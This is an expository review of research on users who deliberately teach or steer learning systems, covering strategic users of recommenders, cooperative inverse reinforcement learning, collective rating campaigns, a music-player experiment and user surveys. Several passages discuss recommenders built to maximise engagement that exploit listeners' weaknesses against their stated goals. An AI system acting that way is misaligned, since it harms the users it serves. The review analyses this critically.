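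If both firms report the true cost, each agent produces 1/6. The price is 2/3, so each firm earns a margin of 1/6 per unit and a profit of 1/36, or about 0.028. Suppose one firm instead reports a lower cost of 3/8. Its agent responds to the reported cost by producing 1/4. The extra supply lowers the price, and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. The price settles at 5/8. At its true cost, the firm that lied earns 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, or about 0.031, while the rival's profit falls to 1/64.

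The lie works because an honest firm's agent finds a good response to what its rival is doing but does not account for the rival also learning from it. A firm that anticipates the rival's learning can give its agent a false cost to make it compete more aggressively.

The rival can mislead its agent too. When each firm chooses its best lie given the other's, both report a cost of 2/5 and produce 1/5, and each firm's profit falls to 1/50, or 0.020, which is 28 per cent less than if both had told the truth. In another of the games, though, mutual lying leaves both players better off, and in a variant of matching pennies, a simple guessing game, it gives them the same payoffs as honesty.

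These users report a cost, which teaches the agent more directly than clicking on videos does, and they gain by influencing a competitor's agent. Someone who uses a music app alone has no such competitor. The result matters more for people whose agents bid or bargain against other agents, because it means that users may give dishonest instructions even to an agent that follows them faithfully.

### When teaching is the best joint plan

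In other settings, the user and the system both do best when the user teaches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, θ. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The two act, observe each other's actions and collect rewards as the situation changes. The best joint plan is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

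The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring people's goals from their behaviour by assuming that they pursue those goals efficiently. It treats people as naive users. In the cooperative game, the human may do better by acting less efficiently and more informatively. The robot will use what it learns to serve the human later, so teaching needs no separate reward.

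The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who doesn't look ahead makes two staples. A robot that assumes the human chose this way infers that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at the start to gain 4.1 later.

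In the best plan for this game, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a naive human does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if they earn less immediate reward. They also simulated a robot learning which parts of a map were valuable. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator visited both good areas. The teaching demonstrations worked better on every measure across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences.

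Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve such games, which let them study larger ones. In the solutions, the human again taught the robot, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human got more value as a result.

Both papers describe the best possible plan, which real people may not find or follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to carry out the human part of the plan. Their model also makes the strong assumption that the person and the machine share a reward. That may suit a household robot, but it fits a video feed badly if the company earns more when people watch longer than they would like. In Shirali's model, users have to steer an algorithm whose goal differs from theirs, and short-sighted users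 fail to do so.

### When a system misreads a lesson

Even when a robot and a person share a goal, the robot has to infer whether the person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is allowed on the pavement and has to learn, by watching a person choose a path, whether it is also allowed on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't trying to teach is equally likely to take either route, while one who is trying to teach always takes the grass. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

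Suppose the robot starts with a 1/2 probability that grass is forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is an ordinary walker, the probability rises to 2/3. If it assumes the person is a teacher, the probability rises to 1, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walk for a lesson therefore becomes certain of a rule that may not exist. A robot that makes the opposite mistake still sees a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed, which the teacher meant to rule out.

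Milli and Dragan proved that, when a person and a robot share a payoff, mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson is always at least as bad as mistaking a lesson for ordinary behaviour. The proof compares both mistakes with the case where the person behaves ordinarily and the robot takes that behaviour literally. Treating the behaviour as a lesson instead cannot raise the payoff, because taking it literally is the robot's best response. If the person instead teaches, and the teaching is aimed at a literal robot, the payoff with that robot cannot fall, because such teaching is chosen to do at least as well as ordinary behaviour.

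They also tested the two readings on demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants earned points only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. An algorithm then estimated which colours were safe, using each reading. Even for the people who were trying to teach, the literal reading did slightly better than the one designed for teachers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

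One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The standard model of teaching fit better than the model of ordinary behaviour for only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach. In simulations with this mix of people, the accuracy of the algorithm designed for teachers fell to 90 per cent, while that of the literal algorithm hardly changed. Inconsistent teaching explains only part of the result, because 90 per cent would still have been higher than the literal algorithm's accuracy.

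A recommender also benefits from reading actions literally because strategic users may be relying on it to do so. The listener who skips a guilty pleasure expects the service to treat the skip as a dislike. If the service learned to recognise such skips, it could infer that the listener enjoys the song but doesn't want a feed full of similar ones. It could then play the song occasionally if it was designed to serve the listener's goals, but a service designed only to increase listening time could play it often, and the listener would have to find another way to refuse.

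## Theory: when teaching by use makes users worse or better off

When one person teaches a robot, the robot can fairly safely take their actions literally. A recommender must also use many people's actions to work out what each kind of user likes. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) showed in *Recommending to Strategic Users* that people who try to influence this process for their own benefit can leave their whole group worse off, even when the recommender's only goal is to serve its users.

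### Losing value without a conflict of interest

Their game has three stages. First, the recommender commits to a rule that turns any record of what a user consumed into a recommendation, and users know this rule. Second, in a learning phase, or "cold start", the recommender shows new users a variety of items because it has little information about them, and each user decides how much of each type of content to consume. Finally, the recommender applies its rule to the user's record and serves them one type of content from then on.

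A user gets a payoff of 1 from consuming an item they like, −1 from consuming one they don't like, and 0 from skipping an item. The recommender gets the same payoff as the user, so it gains nothing by exploiting anyone. It can still make mistakes, because the learning phase is short and chance affects what the record contains. For example, someone who loves cooking videos may finish the learning phase without having watched one.

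Haupt and colleagues mainly study a recommender that assumes its users are naive and treats what they consume as what they like. A recommender that anticipated strategic behaviour would do at least as well, since it could always use the same rule if it found nothing better. But to find a better rule, it would have to know how common each taste is, and most of the evidence would come from people who were already managing their feeds.

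### A minority that avoids what it likes

In the paper's main example, users belong to a majority or a minority, and there are three types of content. The table gives the chance that a user likes an item of each type, with the paper's parameter ε set to 0.1.

| | Majority content | Mainstream content | Minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority user | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minority user | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

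The learning phase offers each user one item on average, with equal chances of each type. The final stage counts twice as much as one item, so a minority user who ends up with minority content gets 2 × 0.9 = 1.80 from that stage.

A naive minority user consumes everything they like in the learning phase, which is worth (0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.60. In the outcome that Haupt and colleagues describe, minority users instead refuse all mainstream content and consume every minority item, including the one in ten they dislike, so their learning phase is worth (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.27. Some TikTok users in the researchers' survey described something similar.

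The recommender's rule explains why minority users refuse mainstream content. It serves minority content to anyone who has consumed some or whose record is empty, and majority content to everyone else. If a minority user watches a mainstream video and, by chance, no minority content, the recommender classifies them as a majority user and serves them content they never like. A naive minority user has a 19 per cent chance of this happening and an expected total of 2.05 over both stages. A minority user who refuses mainstream content avoids this risk and gets 0.30 + 1.80 = 2.10.

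The paper's case for over-consuming minority content is weaker. Refusing mainstream content is enough to guarantee the right recommendation, so also watching disliked minority items only lowers the total, to 2.07. Over-consumption would help if the recommender served majority content to people with empty records. A minority user would then lose 0.03 in the learning phase but gain 0.04 later, because their record would be more likely to contain some minority content. The paper's algebra also has slips. At these values, its formula makes the "minority" 57 per cent of users, whereas the rest of the example implies about 43 per cent.

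Majority users consume exactly what they like, but their average total of 1.57 is lower than the minority's. This is because just over half of them consume nothing in the short learning phase, and the rule gives minority content to people with empty records. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) again considers majorities and minorities, to study how noisy measurement of preferences affects market concentration and inequality.

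### How a group's habits hurt its members

Refusing mainstream content makes sense for each minority user but harms the others. The recommender learns what minority users like from all of them together, so when some refuse mainstream content, it learns that the group doesn't like it. A member who watches a mainstream video then looks like an outsider, which gives the other members more reason to refuse it too. One person hardly changes what the recommender learns about the group, but the whole group can make it exaggerate how far their tastes differ from the mainstream. Haupt and colleagues prove that, in a population with two types of user, each member of a group that distorts its consumption would do at least as well if the other members stopped distorting theirs.

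In the example, if everyone consumed naively, the recommender would learn that both groups like mainstream content and would serve it in uncertain cases. Minority users would get 0.60 + 1.80 = 2.40, and majority users would average 2.49. Nobody could then gain by acting differently, because minority users would get something they like nine times out of ten whichever group the recommender put them in. So the same users, with the same tastes, can do well or badly depending on the habits their group has settled into.

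This good outcome is possible because minority users like mainstream content as much as their own. Haupt and colleagues prove that some users will distort what they consume, instead of behaving naively, under different conditions: the recommender serves at least two types of content, no user is indifferent between them, no user likes everything or dislikes everything of any one type, and users care enough about the future.

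A recommender can also avoid the problem by ignoring the records and giving everyone mainstream content. Users then have no reason to manage their records, so they consume what they like. The minority gets 2.40 and the majority 2.43. A recommender that had every user's true type could achieve at most 2.40 for the minority and 2.63 for the majority, so without personalisation the majority loses 0.20 and the minority loses nothing. The policy works this well because almost everyone likes mainstream content and the recommender has this information from a source other than the distorted records. If minority users liked mainstream content only half the time, they would get 1.47 from this policy, well below the 2.10 they could get by refusing mainstream content under the original rule.

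The model probably overestimates the harm from a wrong initial inference about a user, because its recommender stops learning after the first phase. In a real feed, a minority user could correct the mistake later by watching minority content, if the feed still showed them some. The model also assumes that users know the rule exactly and that the recommender makes perfect statistical inferences from its data.

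### When looking ahead helps both sides

In the model by Cen and colleagues, strategic behaviour can benefit both the user and the platform, as it did when the horror fan skipped a few comedies. The general result holds when the platform keeps its algorithm and its list of types fixed, and its interests are close enough to the user's. If their payoffs are identical, a user who looks ahead can't do worse than a naive one, so the platform can't either. The same holds if the platform earns something from every click, while the user gains from clicking on things they like and loses from clicking on things they don't. Cen and colleagues describe this as a form of coordination, in which the user supplies information that the platform's crude list of types would miss.

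Skipping content they like helps the horror fan in Cen and colleagues' model but harms the minority in Haupt and colleagues' model, because only the second recommender learns its user types from the users themselves. Cen and colleagues study one user and a platform with three fixed types, so however many viewers pretend to like only horror, the platform judges the next viewer by the same types. In Haupt and colleagues' model, one person's pretence helps shape the types by which the recommender judges the next person.

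Real recommenders mostly learn from their users in this way. The benefit that Cen and colleagues find is therefore most relevant to one person using their own feed while the company leaves the algorithm unchanged.

### What goes wrong when the algorithm changes

Companies often change their algorithms, and they use old data to predict what each change will do. Cen and colleagues show that strategic behaviour can make these predictions badly wrong. In one example, a platform considers showing less toxic content.

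An invented example shows how the mistake arises. A service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a viewer likes six of the horror films and four of the comedies. People who click only on horror get a random selection of horror films, people who click only on comedy get a random selection of comedies, and everyone else gets an even mixture. The viewer skips the comedies to get the horror feed, where they like and click on 60 per cent of the films, compared with 50 per cent in the mixture.

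The company now considers a filter that would remove five of the horror films this viewer likes and five comedies they dislike. According to the record, the viewer clicks on only one of the five remaining horror films and on no comedies. The company therefore predicts that the viewer's click rate will drop from 60 to 20 per cent, and it may decide against the filter. But with the filter, the viewer would skip horror instead of comedies, get a feed of comedies and click on 80 per cent of them. If the viewer had been naive, the record would have included clicks on the four comedies they like, and the company would have correctly predicted that the click rate would stay at 50 per cent.

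If the company drops the filter, the viewer also misses out on a feed they would have liked better. The viewer doesn't account for this loss because they take the algorithm as given. Skipping the comedies was the right choice under the old algorithm, but it hid the information the company needed to improve that algorithm.

A more detailed list of user types doesn't solve the problem. Cen and colleagues prove that even a platform able to represent almost any pattern of behaviour can make a prediction that is about as wrong as possible, even when the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one. A small change can make a strategic user behave completely differently. The proof shows that such a combination of new algorithm and user tastes exists, but not how common it is.

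Adding user types can even lower the platform's earnings. The horror fan does well because the service wrongly classifies them as someone who likes only horror. If the service adds a type that fits their clicks better but comes with a worse feed, they must either accept that feed or click on things further from their real tastes to avoid it. Either response can reduce the number of clicks the service gets.

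Naive users cause neither problem in the model. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform with a detailed enough list can predict naive users' responses to a new algorithm to any desired accuracy, if the algorithm treats similar users similarly. They also find that adding types never hurts a platform with naive users, but this follows directly from an assumption that adding types never hurts while behaviour stays the same.

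### Steering a system that has another goal

The algorithm in Shirali's model maximises the time people spend, even on things they value less. For example, someone may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. Once one of those songs is playing, they let the app carry on, so the service gets more listening time by offering the singer's songs.

Whether this listener has to do anything about it depends on the other users. Suppose the singer holds people's attention for 20 minutes and calm music for 10, and some users prefer the singer. Suppose also that each group refuses the music it likes less. Before the algorithm knows which group a new listener belongs to, it offers whatever brings more listening on average. If s is the share of users who prefer calm music, that means calm music when

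10 × s > 20 × (1 − s)

so the calm listeners have to make up more than two thirds of the users. If they do, the app offers them calm music from the start and they never have to refuse anything. If they don't, each of them has to turn down the singer to show which group they belong to. The burden of steering falls on people whose tastes are less common or bring the company less listening time.

Users who have to steer also have to look far enough ahead. If the tempting item is worth 0.8 and the preferred one 1, that means more than five steps. Over 100 offers, a user who refuses the first tempting item gets a total of 99, while one who accepts the tempting item every time gets 80. Refusing loses the value of one item however long the user stays, while accepting loses 0.2 on every offer.

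These figures may understate the burden, because Shirali assumes that the algorithm already has accurate information about how each type of user behaves, so one refusal is enough to identify the listener. In practice, a service might need many refusals, and the listener might not know whether they were having any effect. Shirali also assumes that users commit to a way of behaving and the algorithm adapts to it. If a company could commit first to ignoring refusals, users would have no reason to refuse. Even in the model, users need to know what is good for them, and many people who stay up watching videos may not have decided whether doing so is good for them.

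### Users who act together

Steering is hard for people with unusual tastes because so many other users influence the system in the opposite direction. Fedorova and colleagues asked what happens if some of those other users decide to help. Their model uses collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from the behaviour of others. Ratings, which can be any measure of interest, such as likes or viewing time, go in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The recommender can't learn the whole table, so it keeps the strongest patterns and drops the weak ones.

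In the basic version, majority and minority users like entirely different items. If everyone rates honestly and the recommender's cut-off keeps the majority's pattern but drops the minority's, majority users get their favourites and minority users get popular items they don't like. The minority's pattern is dropped because the group is too small, not because the recommender is biased against it.

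Other users can change this, as a small invented example shows. One hundred people rate a popular item 1, and nine other people rate a niche item 1. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is here the square root of the number of people, which gives 10 and 3. If the recommender drops every pattern with a strength of 4 or less, it loses the niche pattern and recommends the popular item to all 109 people. Now suppose 25 of the majority also rate the niche item 0.9. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.8, so the recommender keeps it. The nine niche users then get the item they like, and the 25 still get the popular item because they rated it slightly higher.

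More help is not always better. If all 100 majority users give the niche item 0.9, the strength of the weaker pattern falls to 2.2, because liking the niche item now looks like part of liking the popular one. The recommender again gives everyone the popular item. The helpers must also rate the niche item below their own favourites, or the recommender will start giving it to them.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a collective can improve the recommendations of some minority users without making anyone else's worse, if it has suitable members and chooses its rating within certain limits. Their proof concerns "picky" users, who like only one item. They also give a procedure for finding a rating that works. The procedure still works when its inputs are slightly wrong, but they include the recommender's cut-off and the strength of the majority's tastes, which ordinary users would find hard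 to estimate.

The claim that nobody is worse off covers only the recommendations, not the time helpers spend on books or videos they don't enjoy. Counting both present and later use, helpers lose a little and gain nothing for themselves, so the collective depends on people who care about the minority.

The company can gain from a campaign that its users intend as a protest. If it measures success by how well recommendations suit people, the campaign improves its recommendations, and if it measures total engagement, it gains all the extra activity that the helpers contribute, even though they don't enjoy it.

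The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 readers of young-adult fiction to pick two books out of four for each reader. They altered the training data as if readers of popular books had promoted ten little-recommended authors, and trained the model again. Before the change, the model recommended these authors' books to between 7 and 58 per cent of the test readers who had chosen them. After a campaign in which each participating reader added one of the authors' new books and one older book, the figure was at least 90 per cent for every author. The model's overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 per cent.

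The effect is large, but the campaign included 80 per cent of the readers whose correct recommendations contained one of the 30 most popular books. Each author had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test, and the results for the ten authors leave out readers who didn't want their books. A model that had learned to recommend those books to everyone would score just as well with the interested readers, and its overall accuracy might hardly change, because the books would seldom be among the four options for anyone else.

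## Recommender users: a controlled experiment and surveys

In the models, people who look ahead may respond differently to the same song or video when they think a different algorithm is learning from them. A platform can't easily check this in its own records, because a new algorithm also changes what people see. Cen and colleagues therefore built their own music player and varied only what they told people about it.

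### The music-player experiment

The researchers recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online service that supplies paid participants. They excluded people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways, and analysed the remaining 657. Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it. The player picked songs at random from hits in 16 genres, regardless of what the participant did, so differences between groups could not come from one group getting better songs.

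At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the study was a test of an algorithm for discovering music. It would learn each person's tastes and recommend songs, which the person would judge at the end. They told the other half that the aim was to find out what people in general like, and did not mention recommendations. Only the first half had a personal reason to care what the algorithm learned about them.

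In the first session, a warm-up, participants were told to use the player as they would use Spotify or a similar service. Before the second session, one group was told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A third group got the same instructions as before. Some participants in each group were promised recommendations and others were not, which made six groups in all, with participants assigned at random.

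Naive users would behave the same way in all six, because they respond only to the song. The researchers registered their main predictions and measurements before analysing the results, which made it harder to pick out only the differences that looked impressive.

### What the participants did differently

Participants who were told that likes and dislikes counted rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, about 80 per cent more than the 6.4 rated by those who were told that listening time counted. A small change in the instructions made this difference, even though both groups heard songs from the same random selection.

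The group given no new information fell in between. Compared with that group, and after adjusting for warm-up behaviour, hearing about likes added 2.9 ratings and hearing about listening time removed 3.0. The comparison group was supposed to act as it would on Spotify, so if people rate fewer songs after hearing that something else matters more, they probably rate songs on Spotify partly because they expect the service to learn from the ratings. Of those who heard about listening time, 23 per cent rated one song at most, compared with 4 per cent of those who heard about likes.

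The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour. People expecting them rated 3.6 more songs, made 3.0 more fast skips (within five seconds of a song starting) and clicked 6.9 more times on other controls, such as pause. They typically spent about a fifth less time on each song. One in five of them averaged less than ten seconds a song, compared with about one in nine of the others. Cen and colleagues think these participants were going through songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from.

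The promise mainly affected people who were already inclined to give feedback. It raised the share who rated more than 20 songs from 6 to 17 per cent, but the share who rated one or none hardly changed. It also added more ratings for people who often used music services (4.7) than for everyone else (1.5). The theory predicts this difference if frequent listeners care more about good recommendations, though the experiment had too few infrequent listeners to measure it precisely.

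Cen and colleagues found no consistent sign that younger people responded more strongly, although they had expected it. Changes in the number of songs rated went in the same directions for participants over 35 as for younger ones.

### Teaching the algorithm or pleasing the experimenter

People in experiments often do what they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Someone told that an algorithm uses likes, for example, may take this as a hint to press the like button. Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain most of their findings. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they could hardly have guessed that the researchers were comparing people who expected recommendations with people who didn't. The promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned. People told about listening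 time gave fewer likes and dislikes, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons.

These arguments work well against the idea that participants simply did what the instructions hinted, but are less convincing against the possibility that participants were trying to help in a subtler way. Someone told that a study is testing an algorithm that learns their tastes may reasonably conclude that the researchers want plenty of feedback, and may click more on everything to provide it.

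Cen and colleagues also point to differences by age, which they doubt a demand effect would produce. The promise led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more for older participants, while older participants added more ratings. But only the difference in skipping was statistically significant, and people of different ages might try to be helpful in different ways.

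The researchers' remaining evidence is about variation in listening time. A strategic listener who is told that listening time counts should stay longer with songs they want more of and leave the others sooner. This should make their listening times more uneven, even if the average doesn't change. Compared with the group told nothing new, listening times varied about a fifth more among people told that time counted, and about a fifth less among those told about likes. The decrease would be useful evidence against a demand effect, since the instructions about likes didn't mention time. However, neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so this evidence is much weaker than the finding about likes and dislikes.

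### People with nothing to gain also responded

In the formal model, a description of the algorithm matters only to people who expect to get something from the algorithm later, so the descriptions should have had a much larger effect on participants expecting recommendations than on the rest. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this and called the result surprising. The estimates for likes and dislikes are precise enough to rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which only people expecting recommendations respond to the description, but the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

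The researchers suggest that people already believed, from using ordinary music services, that likes are the best way to teach an algorithm. When they had something to gain, they used likes more, regardless of the new description. This would explain why people expecting recommendations did not vary their listening times more, even after hearing that time counted, but not why people who expected no recommendations responded to the descriptions at all.

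Habit might explain this, since someone who manages their Spotify feed every day may carry on doing so in an experiment. These participants had also been told that their behaviour would help show what people in general like. They may have wanted their tastes to count even if they didn't benefit themselves, as when someone corrects a shared model that mostly serves other people. Or they may have been trying to please the researchers. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It gives strong evidence that people adapt to how they think an algorithm learns, and somewhat weaker evidence, from the effect of the promise, that they do so to get better recommendations for themselves.

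### Why the experiment does not measure lost value

The player chose songs at random throughout the two sessions, so participants could not teach it to choose better ones, though some tried. One hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm", they explained. This participant was accepting a small distortion now in the hope of a benefit later. Cen and colleagues leave the question of whether such behaviour makes users better off to future research.

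The shorter listening times suggest that people expecting recommendations may have enjoyed the session itself less, because they may have cut off songs they liked in order to rate more of them. But every session lasted five minutes, so they heard more songs rather than less music, and some people may enjoy sampling. To find out whether they enjoyed the session less, a researcher would need a measure other than clicks and listening times, since strategic users alter both.

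The experiment is convincing because it randomly assigned what participants were told about the algorithm, but this also makes it unlike a real feed. Real services don't usually explain what their algorithms track. People form their own ideas over months and may change them when a tactic seems to fail.

### How many people say they do this

The experiment measures averages, so it cannot show how many participants behaved strategically. A small change by everyone and a large change by a few could produce the same average. Researchers have also asked people directly, and three surveys give fairly similar figures.

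| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Participants in the music experiment | "Talking" to an algorithm or "hiding" things from it | 47% |
| Haupt and colleagues | 100 US TikTok users, winter 2022–23 | Doing something to curate their feed | Nearly 60% |
| Fedorova and colleagues | 100 US users of recommendation platforms, May 2025 | Ever interacting with an item in order to see more like it | 68% |
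| Fedorova and colleagues | The same 100 people | Ever avoiding an item in order to see less like it | 62% |

The rising figures don't show that the behaviour is spreading, because the surveys asked different questions. Fedorova and colleagues asked whether people had ever done it, so someone who did it once, years ago, would answer yes. Haupt and colleagues' definition of curation included following creators, pressing the "not interested" button, and watching more of the kinds of video people want to see. Some of that is hard to tell apart from watching what one likes.

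The 47 per cent figure from Cen and colleagues is less reliable than it looks. Their question gave two examples of strategic behaviour (liking a song to get similar ones, and avoiding an advertisement for fear of getting more) and asked people to explain how and why they did such things. ChatGPT sorted the written answers into "yes", "no" and "unclear" in ten separate sessions. The "yes" share averaged 47 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions, so a single session could easily have produced 30 or 65 per cent.

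All three samples were made up of people who take paid online studies, and they may be more used than most people to thinking about how websites track them. Participants in the music experiment had also just spent about 15 minutes on a study about algorithms. About half of Haupt and colleagues' respondents were aged 40 to 69, older than TikTok's typical users.

People may also adapt without knowing it, so surveys may undercount those who do. After the music experiment, 53 per cent of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. But the others also rated about 3.4 fewer songs when told that listening time counted, a drop at least as large as among those who reported a change.

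### Holding back and giving extra signals

How much users lose by behaving strategically depends on whether they give up things they enjoy or just press a few more buttons. Haupt and colleagues asked whether people would use TikTok differently if it had a private mode that did not record what they watched. The answer helps show which they do, since anyone who now avoids a video because of its effect on their feed could watch it freely in that mode.

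Most said they would change nothing. Forty-five gave no reason, and another 14 said a private mode would make their feed less personal, so they wanted TikTok to learn from them. Twenty-eight said they would watch different things. Ten of these wanted to watch content they didn't want to be associated with, such as embarrassing videos, which is mainly a privacy concern. Nine would watch things they enjoyed but didn't want to "clog" their feed, and nine would explore new subjects.

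Nearly 60 per cent said they curated their feeds, but at most 18 per cent both said they would watch more widely if TikTok weren't learning from them and gave reasons connected with their feed. Much of the curation may therefore involve giving up little that people want to watch. The answers are predictions about an imaginary feature, though, and people who have avoided a subject for years may no longer notice that they avoid it.

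Some respondents clearly gave up present enjoyment. One TikTok user sorted videos into "correct" and "wrong" categories, watched the correct ones to the end even when they were dull, and skipped the wrong ones. Another pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't enjoy, to get away from a feed that had become too dark. One person in the music survey didn't press "like" on songs they enjoyed, because they might enjoy only one song by an artist and didn't want a feed full of the artist's other songs.

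One person left a playlist running for a day or two to get recommendations in a particular genre. Another deliberately misled YouTube by liking videos they disliked, disliking ones they liked, and walking out of the room while something played. This person had more or less given up on YouTube learning their tastes, and wanted to be "purposefully unpredictable" so that it would keep offering new things. They found the videos they really wanted through their subscriptions.

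An easier tactic is to keep some activity away from the system. Several participants in the music experiment mentioned private browsing, and one kept many YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend would not affect their usual recommendations. Another worried about letting friends search for music on their phone. In the earlier cat-video example, the best result for the user was to watch the video without the app learning from it, and a second account roughly achieves that. But the user has to remember to switch accounts, and loses anything useful the service might have learned.

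People also try to influence what others see. Of the 20 respondents in Fedorova and colleagues' survey who had interacted with something for this reason, 16 mentioned promoting particular sources they liked or supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman raising money for a personal cause. Twenty respondents, some of them the same people, had avoided interacting with something so that others would see less of it. Eight of these 20 wanted to limit content they considered harmful, such as a sensational news post on Facebook that one respondent ignored to avoid spreading it. These people did not expect better feeds in return, although boosting a video may well have affected their own recommendations too.

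### Beliefs about how the algorithm works

In Fedorova and colleagues' survey of 100 people, 92 thought that their interactions affected their own recommendations. Only 57 thought that their interactions affected other people's, and 28 weren't sure. Many users may therefore be training a partly shared system while thinking of it as their own.

Researchers call users' informal explanations of an algorithm "folk theories". *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommenders, concludes from earlier research that these theories guide the many ways people deliberately shape their feeds. The theories can be detailed but poorly tested. One TikTok user would click on a video, leave it, click on it again and then search for the topic. "I don't know if that actually works but it seems to", they wrote. Feeds constantly change for other reasons, so a tactic that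 does nothing will sometimes appear to work.

Haupt and colleagues asked people what they would watch to steer TikTok towards or away from a topic. To get more sport, most chose a video about cutting beards over the other option, and to get less make-up, most chose American football. More than half explained their choices by saying that these subjects are usually associated with men or women. They were guessing that TikTok groups viewers by gender and that they could move between groups. The survey did not test whether TikTok would respond as they expected. If users do act on this guess, some will watch stereotyped videos that don't interest them, and their choices may add apparent evidence for the stereotype to the data a recommender learns from.

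Users can also be wrong about what an app takes in. In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 adults, most of them users of Instagram or TikTok. The interviewees expected these apps to apply AI to what they provided on purpose, such as posts and likes. The researchers then let them try models extracted from the apps. The TikTok model estimated age and gender from the phone's camera, and the Instagram model scored a picture for more than 500 concepts. Two weeks after the last interview, 8 of the 17 people who answered a follow-up survey said they had changed their behaviour.

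This suggests that new information about a system can change how people use it outside a laboratory, but it is weak evidence that they try to teach the system. The interviewees were mostly uneasy about the apps collecting data on them, which is a reason to hide information rather than to steer recommendations. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers told participants that they themselves didn't know what the apps used the models' outputs for.

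### Contract reviewers who could see what they had taught

Unlike most people who teach a feed, users of Kira, a program for reviewing contracts, get a clear indication of whether their teaching worked. They highlight examples of the kind of clause they want, and Kira trains a model to find similar ones. It then lists the clauses the model found correctly, the ones it missed and the ones it picked out by mistake. Users can change their highlighting and train the model again.

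In *Dancing with the AI Devil*, Mikhail, Roegiest and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine people who trained models this way and had used Kira for two years on average. The researchers call all nine legal professionals, though they also report that only five had a legal background and the others were experts in different fields.

The interviewees had changed how they highlighted. When teaching a new concept, they often marked more text than they would for a human colleague, to give the model more context. With experience they learned when this helped and when it made the model pick out too much. Some split a complicated concept into narrower parts that the model could learn separately. All of them used the model's mistakes as a guide. One described highlighting clauses with a dollar amount in the title, noticing that the model also picked out titles without one, and wondering whether to add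 those to the examples. Another kept a list of which scanned documents had worked and which hadn't.

Some also began to judge their own work by the model's. One interviewee described Kira as showing how well they had highlighted and what they had apparently missed. This comparison could help a reviewer find an overlooked clause, but it could also lead them to drop a correct highlight because it differed from the model's output. Several interviewees made spot checks to avoid relying on the model too much.

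These users were teaching openly, with a tool designed for it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often people teach a system through ordinary use. The study adds to the surveys an example of teaching under better conditions. The interviewees could see the result, correct it and stop when the model was good enough. Most of the occasional trainers stopped at that point. The interviewees also benefited in their own work, so the extra highlighting seems more like an investment than a loss, but Mikhail and colleagues did not measure whether the changed highlighting produced better models or how much time it took. Three of the four researchers worked for the company that made Kira, and the interviewees were its customers.

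### Chatbot users

People who use chatbots have fewer obvious ways to see what a system has learned from them. ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training unless they opt out. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, cite earlier studies in which many users did not know about this option or did not understand how it worked. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) likewise notes that many people may not realise that chatbots can learn from what they type. A person who doesn't know that a conversation may train a model has no reason to use the conversation to teach it.

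People seem to know more about memory, which has effects they can see. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied 20 people who used ChatGPT for software development. Fifteen knew that information could carry over between conversations, and 12 knew about the Memory feature or Temporary Chat, which keeps a conversation separate. After learning more, one participant said they would turn memory off or use temporary chats for some tasks. Others were happy for ChatGPT to remember them as long as it helped. Participants tended to prefer that it remember details about a project rather than about themselves, perhaps because they want it to know how their code is organised without being influenced by their hobbies.

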